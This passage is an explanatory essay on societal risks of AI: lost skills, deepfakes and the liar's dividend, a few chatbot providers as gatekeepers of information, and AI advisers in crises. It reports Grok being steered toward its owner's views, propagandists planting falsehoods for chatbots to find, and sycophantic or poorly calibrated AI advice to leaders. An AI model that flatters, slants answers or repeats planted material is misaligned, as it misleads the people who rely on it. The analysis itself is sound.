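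A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect, and the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%.

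Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive in a way that wears off once the AI is gone for good. If so, doctors would probably recover during a long outage, but might do badly in its first days. There is also a little evidence that AI can help to train doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with this kind of AI performed better later, but the study included only six people.

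### Learning with AI

Experiments on learning give clearer results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could have been due to chance.

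How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while another 12 who asked it for explanations or about concepts averaged 65% or more. But these groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more interested in learning to begin with. The programmers also had at most 35 minutes to learn the library and took the quiz right after the tasks, so the results don't show what people would know after using AI for a year.

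In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had participants practise fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly in practice, and the AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone before they had AI. This time the AI group solved 71% and the others 77%, which is probably the better estimate of the gap.

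Most of the harm in the second experiment occurred among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Both groups had started with similar scores, but participants again chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so people might try harder in a real emergency.

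People may also fail to notice that they have learned little. In the board game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished with about 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without it. Once the help was gone, they had no reliable advantage, yet they still rated their own performance more highly than the other players rated theirs.

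Better-designed AI can reduce the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Compared with students who never had AI, those given unrestricted AI scored higher in practice but lower later, when they worked without it. A version that guided students largely avoided this harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial based on a law examination, in which a system designed for teaching produced larger immediate learning gains than an ordinary assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). The difference is sizeable, but the trial compared two AI systems, so it doesn't show that students learned more than they would have without AI.

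These experiments are good evidence that asking AI for answers can stop people from learning, but weak evidence about whole societies. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the largest datasets on AI use don't measure what users learn.

### When lost skill becomes dangerous to a society

The most obvious danger is an AI outage. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, or 1.2 million a week. If every AI system failed and hospitals coped so badly that deaths rose by 10%, a million extra people would die in about two months. Such a long, total outage seems unlikely without a war or an enormous cyberattack, because different companies run the main systems and engineers would be working to restore them. Hospitals would also know that the AI was gone, so they could postpone routine work and bring back retired staff. In most scenarios of this kind, lost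 skill makes another disaster worse.

A change in conditions is harder to notice, because the AI keeps giving answers. Suppose a new virus causes symptoms that look like an ordinary illness, and hospitals everywhere follow an AI whose training data doesn't include the virus. Patients get the wrong treatment until a doctor suspects a problem and investigates. If doctors have lost the skill or confidence to do this, the discovery might come weeks later, and in a fast-growing epidemic that delay could cause a great many deaths. An AI that was good at spotting unusual patterns might detect the virus sooner than any doctor, so dependence would be most dangerous if the AI was excellent on familiar cases and poor on new ones.

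The most worrying errors are those nobody can recognise. Poor checking doesn't always make a society less safe. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and people catch 90% of its errors, 0.1% get through, which is the same on average as an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time and has no human checkers. But without checkers, an error can continue indefinitely, especially if it does its damage slowly. For example, an AI might approve a food additive that causes disease 30 years later, when nobody remembers how to trace the cause. The effects would have to be very hard to connect to their source for the error to last forever, but of the three dangers, this one comes closest to permanent lock-in.

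Societies could also gradually lose the ability to check AI answers as experts retire. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Enrique Ide in which companies automate the work of beginners, who then no longer learn from experienced colleagues. If a country has 1,000 specialists, 4% of those remaining retire each year and nobody replaces them, about 360 are left after 25 years. The first few years might look like a success, since the remaining specialists still catch errors and companies save money on training. Rebuilding the profession could take decades, particularly if too few specialists remain to teach it.

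One precaution is to have some experts regularly work without AI, as the Polish doctors did on days when it was off. Hospitals could compare results from days with and without AI to see whether doctors were losing skill. They could also give a sample of cases to doctors who hadn't seen the AI's answers, which would help show what the AI was missing.

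## Loss of trusted evidence

Even skilled people need evidence they can trust. A doctor who reads X-rays perfectly will give the wrong treatment if someone has faked the image, and may give none if she mistakes a real image for a fake. Courts, journalists and voters also depend on recordings, documents and eyewitness reports, and AI can now imitate all of these. *Synthetic media* are text, images and recordings that AI has generated or altered. A *deepfake* is a synthetic image or recording that falsely shows a real person doing or saying something.

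### Why evidence settles disputes

Evidence is informative if it is much easier to produce when the claim is true than when it is false. A tenant who paid the rent can show the receipt, while one who didn't has to forge it. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that many institutions rely on proofs that used to be hard to fake. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a video meeting with people who seemed to be senior colleagues, but fraudsters had built the meeting from publicly available recordings. It was reasonable to treat familiar faces and voices as proof of identity when hardly anyone could imitate them.

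Evidence also settles disputes because people expect others to accept it. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 100 factory workers have each seen a video of a dangerous gas leak at their plant. The owner will repair the leak if at least 60 refuse to work, but will sack the strikers if fewer do. All 100 believe the video, but the owner has called it a deepfake, and each worker guesses that only half of the others still believe it. They all expect a strike to fail, so they go to work despite knowing about the leak. If an inspector had confirmed the leak in front of them all, each would have seen the others find out, and they could have gone on strike together.

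### Believing fakes and doubting real evidence

People can make mistakes by believing a fake or by dismissing something real. Ferrara calls these errors credulity and cynicism. Someone who rejects every video avoids credulity but learns nothing from the real ones.

Some extra doubt is reasonable as fakes spread, although it makes genuine videos much less convincing too. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that soldiers attacked a village, and then you see a video of the attack. If the attack happened, a real video had a 50% chance of appearing, and if it didn't, a fake had a 0.5% chance of appearing. By Bayes' rule, the attack is now about 92% likely. If the chance of a fake rises to 5%, the same video makes the attack only 53% likely, and at 25% the figure is 18%.

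Spotting fakes would restore some of that weight, but people are bad at it. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 US adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated, and classified 62.5% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%. Overconfident participants were more willing to share the videos. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged 64% of real clips to be real, but they said the same of 57% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions. At those rates, a viewer who decided that the village video looked real should raise their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 53% to 56%. The study used only six Veo 3 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still images may be harder to judge. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54% accuracy on deliberately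 difficult examples.

Outside a study, people can spot fake videos more reliably by checking who posted them and whether anyone else filmed the same event. But they might also miss more fakes, since someone scrolling through social media isn't looking for them.

A fake video can influence people even when they know it is fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a deepfake when judging someone's guilt, although researchers had told them beforehand that it was fake. This included some who believed the warning. The wording of the task may explain part of this result, but an Arizona judge made a similar mistake. At a sentencing for manslaughter, the victim's family showed an AI-generated video in which he forgave his killer. His sister had imagined the words. The family disclosed that the video was AI-generated,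 but the judge still treated the forgiveness as the victim's own. An appeal court overturned the sentence in September 2026, as Brown (2026) reports in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*.

### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the report fake. In the statement, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

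After written reports, the two versions of the tactic raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32% to 34% opposed one who claimed the story was fake. The tactic was much weaker against video. It had no significant effect in three of four tests, and in the fourth, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

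The remaining experiment found no significant difference between a claim of fakery and a plain denial, so the dividend may come more from the old benefits of denying things than from AI. The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence, though participants saw only one or two of them.

Video may since have become easier to dismiss. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each watched a real clip of an American politician slurring their words and read a claim that the politician was drunk. Politicians who called the clip a deepfake received leadership ratings about 1.2 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who apologised. But apologising means admitting guilt, which could itself lower the ratings. People's belief that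 the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The result is a reason to doubt that video is still safe from the tactic, but it's much weaker evidence than a comparison with politicians who stayed silent would be.

### Doubt in wartime

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six social networks in nine days. One apparently AI-generated video showed him lying on rubble. When Netanyahu gave a press briefing, people claimed that a blurred frame showed six fingers and that the briefing must be fake. He then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands, and people claimed to find errors in that video too.

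The best evidence that the café video was real came from outside the video. The café posted its own photographs of the visit, and older pictures of the interior matched the footage. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three independent teams of experts also found no significant sign of AI manipulation. But Grok, X's built-in chatbot, had told users that both the briefing and the café video were fake. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that doubts continued even after Netanyahu opened a press conference by saying he was alive.

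Ordinary video compression caused some of the suspicion. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) similarly found that visual distortion sharply reduced the credibility of a real video, though the experiment used only one video for each condition. Genuine war-zone footage is often blurred or shaky, so it may be especially easy to dismiss.

The number of posts doesn't show how many people believed the rumour, because some may be jokes or denials. Neither Tuquero nor Chowdhury describes a government or military decision that the rumour changed. Doubts about whether civilians are in danger are more worrying. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) describes a photograph of freshly dug graves after a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it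 was real.

During earlier strikes on Iran in June 2025, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating the deaths until they saw the effects themselves. Many distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague or inaccurate. AI-generated emergency alerts also circulated alongside the official ones. Rigot and Alimardani attribute much of the distrust to decades of official lies, so it is hard to say how much AI added to it.

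Lost trust in evidence could plausibly kill people by leading them to ignore warnings, but it would cause a million deaths only in an enormous disaster. If ignoring a warning raised a person's chance of dying by five percentage points, 20 million extra people would have to ignore it for a million more to die. Only something like a nuclear war or a severe pandemic threatens that many people at once, so the distrust would make a separate danger worse.

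### How courts have coped

Courts have caught some fakes and rejected some false claims of fakery. In September 2025, a California judge threw out a lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake videos of a witness. Her mouth did not match her words, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. The plaintiffs tried to blame her for one of the videos, but eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the file's data listed the source as an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. EDRM, an organisation for people who work with electronic evidence, adds that the judge became more suspicious when a plaintiff said that some witnesses shown in the disputed evidence were dead or unreachable. A better fake might have looked real, but the court could still have asked to question the witness.

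The Iowa Supreme Court dealt with the opposite problem in 2026, when a man convicted of sexual abuse argued that a video of the crime could have been a deepfake. Police never found the device that recorded it. But the victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on his hand, and the defence had no evidence that anyone had altered the video. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court upheld the conviction.

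Judges have months to examine evidence, and they can question witnesses and punish people who lie. Someone deciding whether to leave a city tonight has neither that time nor those powers.

### Signatures, watermarks and trusted checkers

A file's *provenance* is the record of who or what made it and how it has changed since. A *digital signature* can protect this record. For example, a camera can calculate a short code from a recording and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from that camera and that the file is unchanged. The check fails if even one pixel has been altered. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity is developing standards for such records, which can also list later edits.

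Some companies instead mark what their AI generates. Google uses SynthID to hide a *watermark*, a signal that software can detect, in its models' output. German fact-checkers used SynthID to help expose a fake video of Netanyahu's rescue, according to Particle.news' *Fact-Checks Knock Down Viral Claims Netanyahu Is Dead or an AI Double*.

Some cameras and phones can already sign what they record, but adoption is patchy, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a video is fake. In the cases above, people authenticated real recordings through testimony, matching photographs and forensic tests. A missing watermark doesn't show that a video is real either, because, as Ferrara points out, people can remove or weaken watermarks or use AI that doesn't add them. Ferrara also notes that detection software struggles with compressed files.

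A signature also can't show that a caption is true. During the Netanyahu rumours, people shared unrelated videos as footage of his brother's burning house. A signed record of where and when each video was filmed could have exposed this quickly. But the same record could help a repressive government find whoever filmed its police.

Trusted intermediaries can handle some of these problems by checking evidence for other people. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a team that examines suspected deepfakes, and rights groups now ask the team to check real footage before anyone challenges it. This could shorten later disputes, but somebody has to pay for the checks. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting."

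### Whether people could rely on sources again

Photography is less than 200 years old. Before it, courts, merchants and governments settled disputes by asking who had made a claim and whether that person was reliable. If recordings lose their value, people may do this again. The Iowa case supports this reply, since a witness gave the video its value as evidence.

Recordings let people with no reputation contradict those in power. A video from an unknown villager can show that a minister is lying. If people go back to judging claims by who makes them, the minister regains the advantage.

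The reply also depends on people agreeing about which sources to trust. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23% to 33% of participants who had seen no claim of fakery said they trusted the media. If each group trusts only its own sources, its members may be confident about the facts but unable to act with anyone else, like the workers at the leaking factory.

People also need to know that a message comes from the source they trust. In March 2026, a fake screenshot imitated a post from Netanyahu's office calling the rumours about him unconfirmed. Digital signatures could help, because an office or newspaper can sign everything it publishes. But the source must also be able to find out the truth. A newspaper with no reporters at the scene may have to judge the same doubtful videos as its readers. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*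 (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes how public claims rest on chains of testimony, official certification and unspoken trust, which dishonest people can exploit.

The reply is probably right that societies would not lose every means of settling facts. It is least convincing for emergencies, when people have little time and may already distrust their government. They may then turn to whatever answers fastest, as some X users did with Grok in March 2026.

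## A few AI companies as society's source of information

When people can't judge a video or a rumour for themselves, they may ask a chatbot, and a handful of companies run nearly all the popular ones. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. In November one of its product leads gave the same figure for ChatGPT alone, according to the research firm Sacra. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). A monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month, so Gemini is probably further behind than it appears from these figures.

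Rijo also cites figures from the measurement company Comscore for seven AI assistants in the United States. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. The two companies behind them still handled about 80% of prompts, down from 87%. Comscore did not publish its margins of error.

### What people use chatbots for

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey of dozens of countries, reports that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. Far more people get news from social media and video networks (54%) or television (52%), according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Press Gazette (2026) reports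 that chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

News is only part of what people need to know. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 13% said they used chatbots to get news. Pew also found that 42% used them to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. A wrong answer about a drug could easily do more harm than one about an election.

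Publishers worry that people who get an answer from AI won't visit the site it came from. In the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of people said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from a search engine. Most of this gap exists because few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% did in the countries where the survey asked this question, so about 44% of those users said they always or often click through, though some may be exaggerating. Southern (2026) reports in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that visits from AI tools have grown but remain a small share of websites' traffic.

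The AI summaries that appear above search results may be a bigger threat. When Pew Research Center tracked Americans' browsing in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) says that Google's search queries are growing at their fastest rate in five years, but Google also writes the AI summaries shown above its results.

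Lost traffic to news sites matters to everyone who uses AI for facts, because chatbots rely on reporters to cover places like courtrooms and hospitals. If one of a region's two newspapers closed, every chatbot would have less information about that region, and competing chatbots might all repeat the remaining newspaper's mistakes.

### What a provider controls

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether the tap water in her town is safe. The company that runs the chatbot can influence the answer in several ways:

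- It chooses the *training data*, which may or may not include past reports of contamination.
- It writes *instructions* that the user normally doesn't see, such as telling the model to prefer official sources.
- It decides which web pages the chatbot searches and how to *rank* them.
- It sets the rules for *refusals*, so the chatbot might decline to discuss the risk and send her to the water company.
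- It can *update* or replace the model overnight, so that she gets a different answer tomorrow without knowing why.

The company also decides who gets which model. In October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models those accounts could previously use. Google gave no reason on its help pages, according to Rijo.

A search engine has some of this power, because most people look only at the first few results. But it traditionally shows pages that other people wrote, so a user can see when a laboratory and a water company disagree about whether water is safe. A broadcaster writes its own reports, but it gives everyone the same ones in public, so a rival can record a false claim and expose it. A chatbot provider selects the sources and writes the answer, and each user sees that answer in private. If it told one town that its water was safe and another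 that it wasn't, people might not find out for a long time.

The role of AI companies could grow. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, describes possible AI "archivists" that would reorganise stores of knowledge and so affect what later generations can find. This would go further than a search engine burying a page, because an archivist could change which records anyone can consult. The paper also warns that human review of AI's work could become obsolete.

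### Ordinary error

The largest test of AI answers to news questions comes from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated fact from opinion and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

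The 20% figure is probably the most relevant, since an answer can be true even if it cites the wrong page. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they are not neutral judges, and the study didn't test human-written summaries the same way. The models tested are now more than a year old. The study is still a useful warning that the same products can make many mistakes in many languages at once.

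### Steering by the owner

Elon Musk's xAI provides the clearest examples of a chatbot's answers changing to suit its owner. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a concern Musk often raises. *The New York Times* later compared versions of Grok and found that updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the political questions tested.

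Other incidents are harder to interpret. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and xAI apologised. Presumably nobody at xAI wanted that result, but it shows how a small change in instructions can affect the answers many people receive.

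It can also be hard to tell steering from error. The British magazine Prospect describes a user who asked Grok about footage of a protest against President Trump in Boston. Grok wrongly identified it as a 2017 rally, and Senator Ted Cruz was among those who spread the resulting claim that the crowds were fake. Prospect suggests that the cause could have been bias in the model or just the difficulty of tracing a video. An outsider can hardly tell which without access to the company's records.

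### Pressure from governments

A government that wants to influence what people read may find it easier to pressure three AI companies than 3,000 newspapers. China has required public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" since 2023. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general sent letters to four technology companies demanding information about why their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The letters didn't require any changes, but a company might change its chatbot's answers to avoid an investigation.

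At a panel in Washington in September 2026, the lawyer Megan Iorio said that the largest free-speech danger in this area is probably that people in government want to control information and viewpoints (NetCaucus, 2026). She also rejected both the view that everything a chatbot produces is protected speech and the view that none of it is. It is therefore uncertain how much protection American companies would have against such government pressure.

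### Material planted by outsiders

Outsiders can influence a chatbot without the provider's help by publishing material for it to find. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems to do this. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. Later that year, academic researchers tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation.

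The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. The academic researchers thought the problem arose mainly on obscure subjects, where a chatbot finds few reliable pages. If they are right, planted falsehoods would be less dangerous on well-covered subjects such as childhood vaccines. But a new disease has few reliable pages about it for the first few weeks, and a propagandist could publish falsehoods before scientists publish their findings.

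### Narayanan's "truth oracle"

Chatbots may become much more important as sources of fact. *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an October talk by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan argued that many once-common chatbot errors have become rare because chatbots now search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data, as well as predicting the next word. He expects public trust to catch up, as it did with Wikipedia, and thinks people could treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" in about a decade. People would then ask chatbots "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, and journalists would be left with contested questions and storytelling.

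Narayanan said that this outcome was neither inevitable nor necessarily good. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that he wants journalists to have a say in how AI companies design their algorithms, and that he suggests a broad coalition could support a tax on AI and social media companies. He thinks the "real crisis" is that publishers depend more on chatbots for distribution than an AI company depends on any one publisher, so the company can pay less than the journalism is worth.

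Current attitudes give his forecast some support. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Trust might therefore grow with use, although people who already trusted chatbots were probably more likely to start using them. The comparison with Wikipedia is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody outside the company can see who changed a chatbot and correct it, as anyone can with a Wikipedia article.

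### What limits a provider's power

Competition limits each company's influence. ChatGPT's American market share fell 20 percentage points in six months, so people can switch. But false answers will make people switch only if they notice them, and rival chatbots often make the same mistakes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several developers, which would at least stop one company's update from affecting every ministry at once.

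Downloadable models help in another way, because a developer can't alter a copy that someone already has. A university could keep old copies and compare their answers with those of newer models. Most people won't run their own model, though, and a downloaded copy still reflects its developer's original choices.

Leaked instructions have also revealed attempts to steer a model's answers. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. After the South African incident, it began publishing Grok's instructions. Publishing them is useful, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that came from training.

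Auditors can find such a bias by testing a company's answers. If the company slanted 1% of its answers on some topic, an auditor who asked 300 questions would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one slanted answer, though she would still have to recognise it. But if the company slanted answers only for users in one region, an auditor elsewhere could ask a million questions and find nothing. To detect this, auditors would need access to the company's systems or the help of many ordinary users.

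Users can also protect themselves by checking what chatbots tell them. The Reuters Institute found that people who click through from a chatbot are more likely than search users to do so to check a claim. But a third of those who use chatbots for news use them to assess whether a source is reliable, which makes sense only if the chatbot's assessments are more accurate than their own.

### Whether one accurate source is safer than several worse ones

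A popular chatbot's mistake would have to be very dangerous to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a fifth of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked how to treat a new disease, and a fifth of those followed a wrong answer. The advice would have to raise those 48 million people's risk of dying by about two percentage points to kill a million of them. Doctors would probably notice something so deadly, and the company could correct the answer for everyone within hours. The danger is much greater if nobody has independent evidence, or if the company or a government wants the false answer to stay.

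Comparing two imaginary societies helps show when concentration is dangerous. In one, everybody uses a source that answers 99% of life-or-death questions correctly. In the other, people are split equally among five sources that each answer 95% correctly and make independent mistakes. The table gives the chance that a particular question leads to disaster, depending on how many people must be wrong to cause one.

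| Share of people who must be misled | One source, 99% accurate | Five sources, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| At least a fifth | 1% | 23% |
| At least two fifths | 1% | 2.3% |
| At least three fifths | 1% | 0.12% |
| Everyone | 1% | 0.00003% |

One accurate dominant source is safer than several less accurate ones when a misled minority is enough to cause a disaster, as in a pandemic that can be stopped only if nearly everyone takes a vaccine. If a disaster requires most people to be wrong, several sources are safer, even if each is less accurate. Lock-in is the extreme case of this, because a false belief is unlikely to last forever if a fifth of the population can see it is false and is free to say so.

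In practice, different companies' models share many errors, so the advantage of having five sources would be smaller than the table suggests. A dominant source might also reduce political division. Kotran (2026), who had warned that deepfakes could set off a series of crises, asks in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* whether AI is instead having a moderating effect, and answers "Definitely maybe".

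The comparison also assumes that the dominant source stays 99% accurate. The more people rely on it, the more a government, a propagandist or the source's owner can gain by changing its answers. Its record of accuracy would also make people slower to suspect a change.

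## AI advisers to leaders in high-stakes decisions

A chatbot would have to mislead tens of millions of people about a new disease to kill a million of them, but it might cause as many deaths by misleading one leader about whether a neighbouring country is about to attack. A president who expects an attack can start a war before most of the public has heard of the crisis, and one who thinks a virus is harmless can delay a country's response by weeks. Leaders such as Mao and Mbeki made deadly mistakes without AI, so it matters how an AI adviser compares with the human advisers leaders already have.

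### Why human advisers agree with their bosses

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that advisers can have a reason to conform even if their boss doesn't want flattery. Suppose a minister wants to know how many tanks a neighbour has near the border. An analyst can estimate the number, and her estimate improves with effort. The minister has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can judge her work only by how close her answer comes to his. This gives her a reason to work hard, but also to find out what he thinks. If her evidence points to 100 tanks and she hears that he expects 200, she may report 160. He then takes her report as support for his estimate, although his estimate influenced it. Prendergast found that an employer may do better to give up this kind of incentive so that employees stay honest.

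In this model, a sensible boss would hide his opinion until the analyst had reported. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests these bosses may want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree.

An AI adviser has no salary or career to protect, but its training can reward agreement much as the minister's incentives do. If a leader asks, "How soon will they attack?", the AI can easily infer that she expects an attack. But she can start a new conversation with the AI and ask a neutral question, whereas a general who has sat through all her meetings already knows what she thinks.

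AI could also make comparing several advisers a weaker defence against yes-men, though it is a common one. If the general, the intelligence chief and the foreign minister all consulted the same model before the meeting, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### How much a leader should learn from a yes

Suppose a president is 70% sure that an attack is coming. She asks an AI adviser that answers yes 95% of the time if an attack is coming and 85% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise her confidence only to

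(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 72%

If she mistakes the AI for an independent source that is right 80% of the time, she will instead calculate

(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 90%

This could decide whether there is a war. If the leader would strike first only when she was at least 85% sure an attack was coming, the AI's answer will persuade her to strike, even though it shouldn't. In 85% of cases where no attack is coming, the AI will tell her that one is, and she will strike. If the AI really were right 80% of the time, she would strike in only 20% of false alarms.

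Asking again makes the mistake worse. A president who treats three yes answers as independent will be more than 99% sure, but three answers from one model with the same evidence may be little more informative than one. A no would be much more informative than a yes, because this adviser rarely disagrees, and it should lower her confidence to 44%.

### Overconfidence without flattery

An AI adviser can also mislead a leader without flattering her. For example, it might predict a 95% chance of attack whenever it detects certain troop movements, whatever the president thinks, even though attacks follow only 60% of the time. That might persuade a doubtful president to go to war. Hiding her opinion from the AI would not help, because the AI is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. To detect the error, she would need a record of its past predictions.

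Such records exist for ordinary forecasting questions, and in public contests AI systems now do about as well as strong human forecasters. But nuclear crises are too rare to provide one. The best available evidence is about whether models give the same advice when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, asking each question five times. In scenarios about an escalating crisis, a model's five answers all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others.

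Each answer came with a short rationale, so a leader who asked only once would see a reasoned recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. But consistent advice isn't necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Fluent explanations may make overconfidence harder to notice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews evidence that they make AI advice seem more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when under mental strain, as a leader in a crisis would be. But people can trust an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues had some participants discuss a donation with an AI, some with another person and some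 not at all. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, and donations did not differ between the groups. People may defer more on questions of fact, such as whether a missile is real, than on how to spend their own money.

### Crisis games

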